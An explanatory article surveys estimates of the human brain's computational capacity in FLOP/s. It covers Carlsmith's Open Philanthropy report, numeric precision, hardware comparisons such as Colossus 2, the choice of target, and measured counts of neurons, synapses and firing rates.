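# Estimates of the computational capacity of the human brain

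## The question, the units and the working parts of the brain

An estimate of the human brain's computational capacity is a figure for how fast a computer would have to calculate to do what the brain does. The usual unit is the FLOP/s, one arithmetic operation per second on two numbers in a format called floating point. People have made such estimates since the 1950s. Some start from counts of nerve cells, others from machines that already do part of the brain's job, and others from the brain's power consumption. Serious estimates differ by many powers of ten.

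The best-known answer comes from Carlsmith (2020), *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Carlsmith judged it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s, a million billion operations a second, is enough to perform tasks as well as the brain does. He put the chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is required at under 10%. Both judgements assume the right software, which may be very hard to create. They are estimates of what would be enough, and an efficient program might need far less. Carlsmith, who trained in philosophy, consulted more than 30 experts and describes his numbers as back-of-the-envelope calculations in a field without a consensus. His two figures differ by a factor of a million, which gives a fair idea of how weak the evidence is.

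Much of the interest comes from AI forecasting. Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil made well-known forecasts of when available hardware would equal the brain. Both recognised that hardware is useless without software, and offered further arguments in response. Newer forecasts use the brain figure as one input among many. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, bases its estimate of the computing power needed for the hardest tasks on Carlsmith's figure of 10^15 FLOP/s. It raises this figure by one to two orders of magnitude, on the grounds that the brain is highly efficient, and allows for a further two orders of magnitude of uncertainty in either direction. The increase makes most sense as an allowance for inefficient software, since Carlsmith himself found the arguments that less computing power would suffice stronger than the arguments that more would be needed.

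Others want a unit of comparison. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) expresses a civilisation's total computing in "brain-equivalents" of 10^16 FLOP/s each, chosen from a published range of 10^15 to 10^17. The unit is offered as a convenience, and the paper does not claim that a machine of that speed would reproduce a mind.

The figure matters more directly for estimating how many digital minds there could be. These are AI systems with traits, such as stable goals and personality, that make them candidates for moral concern. Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, gives an illustration in which the world's AI chips can perform 2 × 10^25 FLOP/s in 2050 and 0.1% of that goes to digital minds. If one mind needs 10^18 FLOP/s, that share could run 20,000 minds (Shiller writes "two thousand", which is a slip). At 10^15 FLOP/s per mind, it could run 20 million.

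### FLOP/s and precision

A computer stores a floating-point number in a form like scientific notation, with a sign, some significant digits and an exponent. Adding, subtracting, multiplying or dividing two such numbers, such as 3.7 × 10^4 and 2.1 × 10^-2, is one floating-point operation (FLOP). FLOP measures an amount of computation and FLOP/s measures a rate, so a machine running at 10^15 FLOP/s for a year does about 3 × 10^22 FLOP.

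The estimates vary so widely that people compare them by orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. A range from 10^13 to 10^17 spans four orders of magnitude, so its top is ten thousand times its bottom. On this scale, the middle of the range is 10^15, although the ordinary average of the two ends is about fifty times higher.

A FLOP/s figure means little until one knows how many bits each number occupies. Four bits can distinguish only 16 values; sixteen bits can distinguish 65,536. Arithmetic on shorter numbers takes fewer transistors, so a chip of a given size and power can do more of it, but, as Shiller points out, each operation is then worth less to the program. The specifications that NVIDIA publishes for its Rubin GPU, an AI accelerator in production in 2026, show how far this moves the total. (An accelerator is a chip built to perform the same operation on many numbers at once.)

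| Bits per number | Peak FLOP/s of one Rubin GPU | Multiple of 10^15 |
|---|---|---|
| 4, skipping some zeros ("sparse") | 5 × 10^16 | 50 |
| 4, all operations performed ("dense") | 3.5 × 10^16 | 35 |
| 8 | 1.75 × 10^16 | 17.5 |
| 16 | 4 × 10^15 | 4 |
| 32 | 1.3 × 10^14 | 0.13 |
| 64 | 3.3 × 10^13 | 0.033 |

So one chip is either 30 times slower than 10^15 FLOP/s or 35 times faster, depending on the row, and anyone who converts a brain estimate into a number of chips has to pick a row first. There is no direct biological basis for the choice, because brains do not do floating-point arithmetic and any FLOP/s figure for them is a rough translation. Carlsmith needs to assume only that enough FLOPs could perform the same tasks, whatever the brain itself is doing.

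Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, holds the record for the computing power of a single cluster. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, put its computing power in late 2026 at the equivalent of 1.475 million H100s, an NVIDIA chip two generations older than Rubin. An earlier Epoch AI page, *Colossus 2*, equates 1.112 million H100s with 2.20 × 10^21 8-bit operations per second. At the same rate, the newer figure is about 2.9 × 10^21. In 2020 Carlsmith compared his estimates with a V100 chip at about 10^14 FLOP/s and the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku at about 4 × 10^17. A single site now exceeds the level he thought unlikely to be needed, at least in 8-bit arithmetic. According to Epoch AI, the record for one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

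These are estimates of capacity, drawn from satellite images, permits and company disclosures. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* cautions that a site may split its chips among many jobs and need not run at full load. It also says its power figures are accurate to within a factor of 1.4 about 80% of the time, an error far smaller than the uncertainty about the brain.

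Memory is a more serious problem. A computer has to store its numbers and move them to the units that do the arithmetic, and Carlsmith assumes for simplicity that it has enough memory and bandwidth to keep those units busy. Computers running real brain models often lack enough of one or the other. He cites Eugene Izhikevich, whose brain simulation would have needed 10,000 terabytes to store the strengths of its connections. Izhikevich didn't have that much memory, so his program had to regenerate the simulated anatomy at every time step. A Rubin GPU holds 288 gigabytes, so storing the connection strengths would take about 35,000 of them, even though a single chip performs four times 10^15 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, also name memory capacity and the links between chips, ahead of raw processing power, as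 the main hardware bottlenecks for simulating mammalian brains.

### How a signal travels

The brain has roughly 10^11 neurons, cells specialised for receiving and sending signals. A typical neuron receives its input on its dendrites, branches that grow out from the cell body. Pumps in the cell's outer membrane keep the concentrations of sodium, potassium and chloride ions different on the two sides, which creates a voltage across the membrane called the membrane potential. Incoming signals raise or lower this voltage. If it reaches a threshold, protein channels in the membrane open, ions flow in, and the voltage briefly jumps. This jump, called a spike or action potential, is an all-or-nothing pulse that travels down the axon, the cell's long output fibre, to the tips of its branches.

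Each tip meets another cell at a synapse, where a thin gap separates the two. An arriving spike opens more channels, which let calcium into the tip. The calcium can then cause small sacs to merge with the membrane and release a chemical called a neurotransmitter into the gap, though some spikes release none. The transmitter drifts across and binds to receptors on the receiving neuron, and these open ion channels that shift the membrane potential at that spot. An excitatory synapse moves the receiving neuron towards its threshold, and an inhibitory one moves it away.

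A synaptic event is the arrival of one spike at one synapse, and most brain estimates assign a large part of their arithmetic to these events. Modellers often summarise all the chemistry described in the last paragraph as a single number, the synaptic weight, which is the typical size of a synaptic event's effect on the receiving neuron. In the simplest models, an event then takes about one FLOP, because the computer only has to add the weight to a running total.

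Synaptic weights change with experience, which neuroscientists call synaptic plasticity. A synapse strengthens or weakens depending partly on the recent activity of the two neurons it connects, over timescales that vary widely. Plasticity is the main candidate for how the brain learns, though neurons also adjust their own electrical properties, and synapses form and disappear.

The brain contains about as many non-neuronal cells as neurons. These include glia, which maintain the tissue and may take part in processing. Neurons also influence one another through neuromodulators that act on whole groups of cells, gases such as nitric oxide, direct electrical connections called gap junctions, and weak electric fields.

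Carlsmith regards this anatomy as basically settled. What the parts compute is far less clear, partly because nobody can record from, or stimulate, all of a neuron's synapses at once. Better instruments might not be enough. In a 2017 experiment he describes, Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulated microprocessor whose every element they could observe. The methods revealed structure in the data but not how the chip processes information.

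The roundworm *C. elegans* illustrates the same point with a real nervous system. It has 302 neurons, and biologists have had its wiring diagram since 1986, yet in 2020 no simulation behaved like the worm across a wide range of situations. Zanichelli and colleagues report that models built on the wiring diagram now reproduce specific worm behaviours. This is progress, but it does not yet show which biological details a model of a human brain could leave out.

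### Running a system and training it

Nearly all brain estimates concern the FLOP/s needed to run a system that already has the brain's abilities, not the computation needed to produce one. Training a neural network takes far more computation than using it once, because training runs the network on a very large number of examples and adjusts its weights along the way. Carlsmith gives the example of ResNet-152, an image classifier that uses about 10^10 FLOP on one picture and took about 10^19 FLOP to train, a billion times as much. At its peak 16-bit rate, a Rubin GPU would process the picture in 2.5 microseconds and complete the training in about 42 minutes.

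A computer fast enough to run a brain-level program could therefore exist well before anyone could afford to train the program. But a network that takes more computing to run also takes more to train, which is why Open Philanthropy wanted an estimate for the brain. Carlsmith's colleague Ajeya Cotra used it as an input to a forecast of when training such systems would become feasible.

Brain estimates often include an amount for learning, which may cause some confusion. This amount covers plasticity in a working brain from one second to the next, but not the computation needed to create an artificial system from scratch.

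### Four methods, and the order of work

Carlsmith distinguishes four ways to estimate the brain's computational capacity. The mechanistic method estimates the FLOP/s needed to model the brain's signalling in enough detail to reproduce its performance. The functional method starts with the FLOP/s a machine needs to do a job that a part of the brain does, and scales up to the whole brain. The limit method uses the brain's power supply and the physics of computation to set an upper bound. The communication method compares brains and computers by how fast they move information between their parts.

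Carlsmith relies mostly on the mechanistic method, and an estimate of that kind has a natural order. It begins with a decision about what the machine must be able to do, because every later choice of what to leave out depends on it. Next comes the level of detail. In his shorter account, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), Carlsmith settles on signals between cells, reasoning that a process inside a cell can affect performance only by changing the signals that the cell sends. A model that gets those signals right can skip or summarise the rest of the cell's chemistry. The total is then a sum:

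FLOP/s for the brain = FLOP/s for standard neuron signalling + FLOP/s for learning + FLOP/s for other signalling

To estimate the first term, the estimator multiplies the number of synapses by the average rate of spikes to get synaptic events per second, then multiplies that by the FLOP needed for each event. Carlsmith finds 10^13 to 10^15 synaptic events per second most plausible. At 1 to 100 FLOP each, this gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, which is also his main range for the whole brain. The estimator must also count the FLOP needed for each neuron's firing, meaning the step from its summed inputs to a spike or no spike. The last step is to consider whether learning and the remaining signals add enough to change the total's order of magnitude.

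The other three methods serve mainly as checks on the sum. If the sum exceeded the upper bound from the limit method, either the sum or the bound would have to be wrong.

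## Deciding what counts as matching the brain

In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated how much computing power it might take to emulate a human brain. As Carlsmith reports, their figures were 10^15 FLOP/s for a model of whole populations of neurons and 10^43 FLOP/s for one that follows the random behaviour of single molecules. The figures differ by 28 orders of magnitude because the second model has to reproduce far more detail. Even the three levels of detail that participants in their workshop found most plausible range from 10^18 to 10^25 FLOP/s, according to AI Impacts (2015), a project that collects evidence for AI forecasts.

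So "the brain's FLOP/s" has no definite meaning until someone specifies what counts as matching the brain. Carlsmith chooses task performance, which he defines by inputs and outputs. One of his examples is reading a paper submitted to the journal *Nature* and writing, within a week, a review as good as the average referee's. Another is solving new problems from the Putnam, a mathematics competition, in six hours with a perfect score. The deadlines matter because FLOP/s is a rate. A computer a tenth as fast could run the same program, but would take ten weeks to produce the same review.

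Joseph Carlsmith wants to estimate how much computation would be enough for a machine to do any task a typical human brain can do, taking the tasks one at a time. The machine need not combine the talents of the best physicist and the best novelist. Brain size varies up to twofold between people, but this hardly matters in estimates this rough. The definition excludes consciousness, moral status and personal identity, insofar as they involve anything beyond inputs and outputs.

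The right target depends on the purpose of the estimate. In Shiller's count of digital minds, for example, a system can qualify without having every trait on his list, so some of these minds might need far fewer FLOP/s than a machine that can do everything a person can.

### Four meanings of "equivalent"

Carlsmith initially thought there might be an accepted meaning for the brain's FLOP/s, but came to doubt it. He groups the possible meanings into four concepts and warns that people slip easily from one to another.

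The broadest standard Carlsmith considers is the FLOP/s required to perform the brain's tasks by any method. This is closest to his own question, and it lets him use many kinds of evidence. But the minimum depends on the most efficient program possible, and the brain provides only indirect evidence about that program. Carlsmith also remarks that if a computer is fast enough in this sense, superintelligent aliens could make it do the tasks, which gives little indication of when humans will.

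A narrower concept requires the machine to work in a brain-like way. This rules out exotic programs and suits estimates built up from neurons and synapses, but it is hard to decide how brain-like the machine must be. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Adam Marblestone, 2019-2020*, Marblestone, then a research scientist at Google DeepMind, distinguishes capturing everything the brain does, including its biological upkeep, from capturing what is computationally relevant. An AI developer can leave out the upkeep. Even then, Carlsmith finds it hard to get a single number without choosing the level of detail arbitrarily.

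Forecasters care about programs that somebody could actually produce, so they need to estimate the FLOP/s required by a system that training or engineering could find, ignoring more efficient programs that nobody will ever discover. That estimate requires assumptions about the training method and the effort available. Resemblance to the brain may serve as a rough proxy for whether a system could be found, since evolution produced the brain and one can try to compare evolution's ability to search with that of human researchers.

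The remaining category covers other analogies with computers, such as counting the brain's parts as one might count a chip's. Carlsmith thinks these either are one of the concepts above or raise their own questions. He also uses a test suggested by Paul Christiano, a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy. A method for measuring the brain's FLOP/s, when applied to an ordinary computer, should give the FLOP/s that computer performs, which is about 10^14 for a V100 chip.

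### Bricks and steel

Carlsmith explains his approach with an analogy. A builder wants to know whether she has enough bricks to build a bridge across a river, but the only bridge she can study is an old steel one. She can work out how many bricks it would take to replace a given amount of steel, then add up the total for the whole bridge. If the total is 100,000, then 100,000 bricks are enough. The minimum could be much lower, because she has studied one bridge rather than the limits of bridge-building. Asking how many bricks the steel bridge is "equivalent" to doesn't help her until she specifies what she wants to know.

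Two very different estimates can both be right. If one researcher shows that 10^14 FLOP/s is enough and another shows that 10^17 is enough, their findings are consistent, and the lower figure is more informative. They would conflict only if the second researcher claimed that more than 10^14 FLOP/s is required. That is much harder to show, because it means ruling out every design that uses less compute. Christiano expects the gap between what is enough and what is required to be small for at least some tasks, where he thinks the brain's methods are close to the best possible and use most of its resources. Carlsmith did not investigate this.

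### Testing the methods on a chip

One can test the mechanistic method, which counts parts and how often they act, on a computer whose speed is known. The MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I, has about 3,500 switching transistors and ran at about 1 MHz, or a million clock cycles per second. If every transistor can switch once per cycle, the chip has 3.5 billion switching opportunities per second. But its instructions take at least two cycles each, and many take longer, so it executes fewer than half a million instructions per second. Counting each switching opportunity as an operation would therefore overestimate the chip's speed by a factor of at least 7,000. The error is even larger in FLOP/s, because the 6502 has no floating-point circuits and needs many instructions for a single FLOP.

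Modern chips show a similar gap. According to *structural estimates of human computation*, a post on the forum LessWrong, a V100 graphics chip performs one FLOP for every 200,000 transistor switches. The post then divides a figure for the brain's logical operations, 1.7 × 10^24 per second, by 200,000 to get 8.5 × 10^18 FLOP/s. That step is weak because there is no particular reason for a brain to have the same ratio as a graphics chip.

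Brain estimates avoid part of the 6502 error because they usually count the spikes that arrive, not every moment when one could have arrived. Updating every synapse once a millisecond would turn Carlsmith's 10^13 to 10^15 synaptic events per second into 10^17 to 10^18 updates. But even a real event might be equivalent to only one transistor switching inside an adder, which is one of Carlsmith's reasons for thinking that less than 10^13 FLOP/s could be enough. Counting events could also give too low an estimate, if a synapse or neuron does something that takes many FLOPs to copy.

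In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied the methods of neuroscience to the same 6502 chip. They used a simulation built from microscope images and treated the start-up of three video games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall) as the chip's behaviour.

First they disabled the transistors one at a time, as a neuroscientist might study brain damage. They found 1,560 whose loss stopped all three games, 1,565 whose loss made no difference, and 186 whose loss stopped just one game. Those 186 belong to general-purpose circuits such as adders, though the result could be misread as showing that some are specific to Donkey Kong. Other methods gave similarly misleading results. The activity of some transistors closely followed the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, although they had no direct role in setting it. The chip's activity, averaged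 over a region, had rhythms much like those of a brain, but these were by-products.

Some results were correct. A statistical test of which regions influence which showed that the registers, the chip's small internal stores, affect the accumulator, where it collects results. When the chip ran Pitfall, though, the test missed the accumulator's influence on the registers. An analysis of all the transistors together identified the clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. But Jonas and Kording never recovered the sequence that engineering students learn, in which a processor fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, passes numbers from the registers to an arithmetic unit and stores the result.

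They warn against generalising too freely from a chip to a brain. A typical neuron has several orders of magnitude more inputs than a transistor, and starting up three games uses only part of what a processor can do. But most of the differences made their job easier. The chip is deterministic, has one type of transistor and is open to any experiment. According to Stanford's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, nobody knows what the brain's modules are, or whether it has a hierarchy like the chip's.

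One can still reproduce a system without understanding it. The simulation ran the games correctly using only the wiring diagram and the known behaviour of a transistor. But at 1,000 clock cycles per second, it took about a quarter of an hour to do what the real chip did in one second. By contrast, a comment on AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* describes the Zilog Z80, another early processor, whose instructions are public knowledge. A modest processor from the early 2000s can imitate it perfectly. Understanding the brain might likewise greatly reduce the number of FLOPs needed to reproduce it.

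The reverse test is to have a person do arithmetic with a pencil. Multiplying two seven-digit numbers, roughly the precision of 32-bit arithmetic, takes 49 products of single digits and about as many additions. At one step per second, the person performs 0.01 FLOP/s. Measuring capacity this way passes Christiano's test, since a V100 set to do arithmetic does perform 10^14 FLOP/s, but it is useless for the brain. It leaves out the work of reading the digits, remembering the method and guiding the pencil, none of which a machine running at 0.01 FLOP/s could do.

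### Analogue, noisy, embodied

A digital machine modelling the brain only has to be precise enough for the task. Some people object to any FLOP/s figure because brains are so unlike computers. For example, brain signals are analogue and can take any value in a range, whereas a digital number has a limited set of values. But if a signal varies at random by 1% from one occasion to the next, storing it to ten decimal places achieves nothing.

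A computer can imitate the brain's noise by generating random numbers, and it does not have to reproduce the noise of any particular brain. Even the same person will not behave identically when given the same problem twice. Predicting exactly what one person will do next would be far harder than performing as well as a person, and perhaps impossible.

Some tasks, such as surgery, take hands as well as a brain, and some processing happens elsewhere in the nervous system. Carlsmith counts only the brain's share of the work. That is a fair way to define the question, though a human body can make a task easier for the brain, so a machine with a clumsier body may need extra computation to do the same task.

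The claim that the brain is not a computer may well be true in the sense that a brain has no central clock and keeps no separate program, but this does not affect the estimate. The target consists of outputs such as proofs, and a simulated mathematician's proof is still a proof. A few writers, including Roger Penrose, make the much stronger claim that no ordinary computer could produce those outputs. If that were true, there would be no figure to estimate.

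### What FLOP/s leaves out

A more practical complaint is that FLOP/s measures only arithmetic. Marblestone points out that the brain stores long-term memories in the same place as it computes, whereas a conventional computer has to find, fetch and update each stored item, which may take many additional operations. He also thinks much of the brain's hardware might be devoted to storing and retrieving information. If so, an estimate that ignores memory omits a large part of what the brain does.

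Bandwidth, the rate at which data can move, is a separate limit, and AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* proposes a separate measure for communication. Latency, the delay before a result arrives, is another limit. A thousand chips in different cities might together have enough FLOP/s to control a body but respond too slowly to catch a ball. Even with adequate hardware, a computer would still need the right software to match the brain.

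Memory can replace arithmetic. Instead of adding two 8-bit numbers, a program could look up the answer in a table of all 65,536 possible answers. In principle this works for any task with a finite set of inputs, but the table soon becomes too large to build. There are about 10^752 possible images of 50 by 50 black or white pixels, and only about 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. Still, if memory were unlimited, the minimum FLOP/s for matching a brain would be close to zero. Carlsmith therefore assumes that memory is adequate but not unrealistically abundant. This makes a limit on memory part of his target, though he gives no figure for it.

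### Simple or complex until shown otherwise

People who agree on the target and the evidence can still reach very different numbers because they start from different defaults. Carlsmith noticed this among the experts he consulted. Some start with a simple model that has had some success and want a strong reason to add anything, while others start with the full biophysical complexity of the cell and want a strong reason to remove anything. Stephen Larson, who works on simulating the roundworm *C. elegans*, prefers to plan for the most demanding case while the question is open.

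The evidence is too thin to satisfy a demanding standard in either direction, so the result often depends on which view is assumed by default. The failure to simulate *C. elegans*, for example, could be a sign of hidden computation inside the worm's neurons. Marblestone thinks it more likely that researchers have trouble finding the right settings for their models, since the worm mainly has to swim and follow food.

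Carlsmith distinguishes between doing neuroscience and predicting what it will eventually find. A scientist may reasonably refuse to discard a mechanism until an experiment shows that it is irrelevant. That is the wrong standard for a best guess, because being unable to rule out a very high requirement does not make it likely. The complex default makes more sense for someone who needs a safe margin, such as a laboratory buying hardware for a detailed simulation, but it will tend to overstate how much computing an AI system needs.

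### A checklist for stating a target

Anyone who publishes or relies on a FLOP/s figure for the brain should be able to answer these questions:

- Which tasks must the machine perform: everything a typical adult can do, a shorter list, or whatever one particular person would do?
- How well and how quickly must it perform them, including any reaction times?
- May it use any method, must it resemble the brain down to a stated level of detail, or must it be something that a stated training process could find?
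- Is the figure an amount that would be enough, the minimum, or a best guess for one type of model?
- Does the total include learning, and does it include work that the body or the rest of the nervous system does for a person?
- How many bits does each number have, and how much memory, bandwidth and delay does the estimate assume?
- Where the evidence runs out, does the estimator assume that the simple model is adequate or that the extra detail matters?

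## Counting neurons, synapses and spikes

The mechanistic method requires the number of synapses and the rate at which spikes reach them. Nobody has counted every synapse in a human brain, so many estimates multiply the number of neurons by a typical number of synapses per neuron, often 10,000. The neuron count is the best measured of these quantities, but it affects the answer least.

### Neurons

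For decades, textbooks put the number of neurons in the human brain at 100 billion. In 2007, Suzana Herculano-Houzel and Roberto Lent informally surveyed senior neuroscientists. Most believed the figure was well established, but none could cite an original source for it (Herculano-Houzel 2009, *The Human Brain in Numbers*).

The usual way to count cells was stereology, which estimates a total from samples. An anatomist cuts a region into slices, counts the cells inside small boxes placed at regular intervals, and multiplies their density by the volume of the region. In *Isotropic Fractionator*, Herculano-Houzel and Lent (2005) argued that this works only for well-defined structures with an even texture, and so not for the brain as a whole. But in *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers*, the stereologists Walløe, Pakkenberg and Fabricius (2014) maintain that modern versions need no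 assumptions about the shape, size or distribution of the cells.

Herculano-Houzel and Lent's own method, the isotropic fractionator, gets rid of the uneven texture by dissolving the tissue:

1. The researcher cuts the brain into regions and grinds each piece in detergent. This breaks the cells open but leaves their nuclei intact, and since a brain cell normally has one nucleus, counting nuclei counts cells.
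2. She adds a dye that makes DNA glow, records the total volume of liquid, and shakes it until the nuclei are evenly mixed.
3. She counts the nuclei in a few tiny samples under a microscope. In *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale*, for example, there were four samples of 40 or 100 billionths of a litre, with 60 to 300 nuclei in each.
4. She multiplies the average density by the total volume to get the number of cells.
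5. To separate neurons from other cells, she adds an antibody that sticks to NeuN, a protein found in the nuclei of most neurons, and measures what fraction of the nuclei carry it.

The counting itself adds little error. If the nuclei are randomly mixed, a count of 60 will typically be off by 13% and a count of 300 by 6%, and averaging four samples halves these errors. A larger worry is that the marker, NeuN, does not appear in some types of neuron, though *Dogs Have the Most Neurons, Though Not the Largest Brain* treats these as too few to affect totals for the major brain structures. *Three counting methods agree on cell and neuron number* found that the method agreed with stereology and with an automated nucleus counter in the visual cortex of a chimpanzee.

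In *Layer-specific cellular composition of mouse primary somatosensory and human temporal cortex*, Plaza-Alonso, Alonso-Nanclares and colleagues (2026) argue that stereology and dissolving tissue either lose detail about the cortex's layers or favour some cell types over others. Instead, they labelled every nucleus individually in three-dimensional images of intact tissue. About 30% of the more than 13,000 human cells they classified this way were neurons. But the work is extremely slow and covers only a tiny part of one cortical area.

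In 2009 Frederico Azevedo, Herculano-Houzel and colleagues reported the best-known result from the isotropic fractionator, an average of 86.1 billion neurons with a standard deviation of 8.1 billion. They studied four male brains, whose totals ranged from 78.8 to 95.4 billion. BioNumbers, a database of biological measurements, lists the result.

Alain Goriely, a mathematician at Oxford, thinks that this is too little evidence for a figure that scientists quote as a fact. The "± 8.1" describes how much the four brains differed from one another, not how close their average is likely to be to the average of all men. For that, Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, used the standard formula for a 95% confidence interval from a small sample:

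86.1 ± 3.182 × 8.1 / √4 billion, or roughly 73 to 99 billion

The multiplier 3.182 is large because the sample has only four brains. Goriely applied the same formula to five women's brains that Lent's group had counted with the same method. They averaged 67 billion neurons, with an interval of 61 to 73 billion, which barely touches the interval for the four brains.

He could not find a convincing explanation for the gap. The women's brains were lighter, averaging 1,291 grams against 1,509, and scaling their neuron counts in proportion to brain weight would raise their average to 79 billion. Within the group of five, however, heavier brains did not have more neurons. The women were also older, at 71 to 84, but neuroscientists now believe that normal ageing removes very few cortical neurons. Different laboratories may also have different systematic errors.

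Lent (2025) defended the figure in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons*, stressing how hard it is to study human brains after death, but he also recommended using such estimates cautiously. Goriely is right about the statistics. All nine brains average 76 billion, and "60 to 100 billion" describes the evidence better than 86 billion. But the ends of that range differ by a factor of only 1.7, which matters little for an estimate of computing power.

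According to Herculano-Houzel, the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps coordinate movement, has 69 billion of the 86 billion neurons but only 10% of the brain's mass. The cerebral cortex, the brain's outer layer, has only 16 billion neurons, but the cortex and the white matter beneath it make up 82% of the mass. The rest of the brain has fewer than a billion neurons.

The methods disagree more about the number of neurons in the cortex. Walløe and colleagues studied 94 Danes and report stereological averages of 19 billion neurons in women and 23 billion in men for the neocortex, which is nearly all of the human cerebral cortex. Counts ranged from 14.7 to 32 billion. They also report 109 billion granule cells, the tiny neurons that make up almost all of the cerebellum's total. *The uniqueness of the human brain* lists three studies of the cortex whose averages are 10.2,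 16.5 and 21 billion. So the number of neurons in the cortex, which contains most of the brain's synapses, is uncertain by about a factor of two.

### Synapses

The gap at a synapse is about 20 nanometres wide, too narrow for an ordinary light microscope to resolve. An electron microscope can show it, along with the sacs of neurotransmitter on one side, but only in very thin slices of tissue. To count synapses by stereology, a researcher compares neighbouring slices and counts a synapse only if it appears in one but not in the next, so that a large synapse running through several slices counts once. Multiplying the number of synapses per cubic millimetre by the volume of the cortex gives a total.

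Bente Pakkenberg and colleagues used this approach in *Aging and the Human Neocortex* (2003) to estimate that the neocortex has about 1.5 × 10^14 synapses. That is about 7,000 synapses per neuron if the neocortex has 21 billion neurons, or about 9,400 if it has 16 billion. The popular figure of 10,000 is therefore a fair approximation for the cortex.

Connectomics, the mapping of every connection in a piece of tissue, provides a more recent check. In *A Petavoxel Fragment of Human Cerebral Cortex* (2024), Alexander Shapson-Coe and colleagues reconstructed about a cubic millimetre of temporal cortex that surgeons had removed from a patient with epilepsy. They cut it into thousands of slices, photographed each with an electron microscope and traced the cells with software. The fragment contains about 57,000 cells and 150 million synapses.

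The cortical volumes that Walløe and colleagues report add up to 514 cubic centimetres in men and 437 in women. At 150 million synapses per cubic millimetre, the whole neocortex would have 7 to 8 × 10^13 synapses, about half of Pakkenberg's figure. This calculation is crude because it assumes that one sample from one patient is typical of the whole cortex, that the software found nearly all the synapses, and that the tissue had not shrunk or swollen relative to the brains whose volumes were measured. Even so, two very different methods agree to within a factor of two.

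Mouse tissue is a poor substitute for human tissue when estimating the number of synapses in the human cortex. In 2025 the MICrONS consortium published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex with about 523 million synapses, roughly three and a half times as many as in the human fragment. Multiplying the mouse density by the volume of a man's cortex gives 2.7 × 10^14 synapses.

AI Impacts uses 1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14 synapses for the whole brain. Scientific American's *The 10 Most Mind-Blowing Discoveries About the Brain in 2025* (2025) gives the popular figure of roughly 100 trillion, or 10^14. Estimates of computing power most often use a wider range, 10^14 to 10^15. The lower end is close to what anatomists have measured. The upper end comes from multiplying 10^11 neurons by 10,000 synapses each, and is much less well supported by measurement.

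That multiplication overcounts connections in the cerebellum. A granule cell typically has only about four short dendrites, each of which receives input from one incoming fibre. The 69 billion granule cells therefore receive about 2.8 × 10^11 connections. Assuming 10,000 each gives 6.9 × 10^14, which is 2,500 times as many and more than four times Pakkenberg's total for the entire neocortex.

Granule cells also send signals, mainly to Purkinje cells, which are large neurons with flat, heavily branched dendrites. A common textbook figure is 200,000 inputs per Purkinje cell. But Walløe and colleagues give only 28 million Purkinje cells in the human cerebellum, so these inputs add just 5.6 × 10^12 synapses. Even at a million inputs per cell, the total would be 2.8 × 10^13, less than a fifth of Pakkenberg's figure for the neocortex.

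The dispute over whether the brain has 86 billion neurons has little effect on estimates of its computational capacity. About 80% of the neurons are in the cerebellum, where an extra neuron is usually a granule cell, which adds only a few inputs.

### Firing rates

A cortical neuron can briefly fire more than a hundred times a second, but most neurons are quiet most of the time. The average rate across all neurons over a whole day is hard to measure, because nobody can record from more than a tiny fraction of them. In *The Cost of Cortical Computation* (2003), Peter Lennie estimated it from the cortex's energy use.

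A neuron uses energy to pump ions back across its membrane after each spike, and the synapses that the spike reaches use energy too. This energy comes from a molecule called ATP. Lennie estimated that a spike in the human cortex uses about 2.4 billion molecules of ATP. He took the cortex's total energy use, subtracted what it needs for everything other than spikes, and divided the remainder by the energy used per spike and by the number of neurons. The result was an average of 0.16 spikes per second per neuron, or about one every six seconds. Across 19 billion neurons, that is 3 billion spikes a second, which together use 7 × 10^18 molecules of ATP.

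Lennie concluded that the available energy allows perhaps fewer than 1% of cortical neurons to be substantially active at the same time. When he instead made assumptions that understate the energy that spikes use, the average firing rate rose to 0.94 Hz, so 1 Hz is a reasonable upper figure for the human cortex.

The argument is strong because it covers every neuron, including those that no electrode has recorded. However, its accuracy depends on the estimate of how much energy each spike uses. If spikes use half as much energy as Lennie estimated, the same supply would support twice as many.

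David Attwell and Simon Laughlin had used a higher rate of 4 Hz for rodents in *An Energy Budget for Signaling in the Grey Matter of the Brain* (2001). They took the rate from recordings, rather than deriving it from the energy supply, and then calculated how much energy the resulting activity would use. A spike uses less energy in a rodent's smaller neurons, so 4 Hz in a rat is compatible with a much lower average in a person.

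Recordings tend to give higher rates than Lennie's, but they are hard to trust as averages because an electrode detects a neuron only when it fires. Shy Shoham and colleagues pointed out in *How Silent Is the Brain* (2006) that electrodes usually pick up far fewer neurons than should lie within their range. They suggested that many of the missing cells fire so rarely that researchers never notice them.

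The bias can be large because firing rates vary so much between neurons. Suppose that nine neurons fire at 0.1 Hz and a tenth fires at 10 Hz, so the true average is 1.09 Hz. A researcher who detects only the most active neuron will report 10 Hz, about nine times the true average. A researcher who instead uses the typical neuron's rate of 0.1 Hz as the average will miss more than 90% of the spikes.

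Recordings from people also miss the nearly silent cells. Most come from patients with epilepsy, whose doctors choose where to implant electrodes based on where the seizures might start, and the tissue there may be diseased. The recorded cells commonly fire at around one to a few spikes per second. These recordings make an average far above a few hertz unlikely, but they cannot show that Lennie's 0.16 Hz is too low.

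### Synaptic events per second

Multiplying 10^14 to 10^15 synapses by firing rates of 0.1 to 1 Hz gives 10^13 to 10^15 synaptic events per second, the range that Carlsmith finds most plausible. AI Impacts multiplies its narrower range of synapse counts by rates of 0.1 to 2 Hz and gets 1.8 × 10^13 to 6.4 × 10^14.

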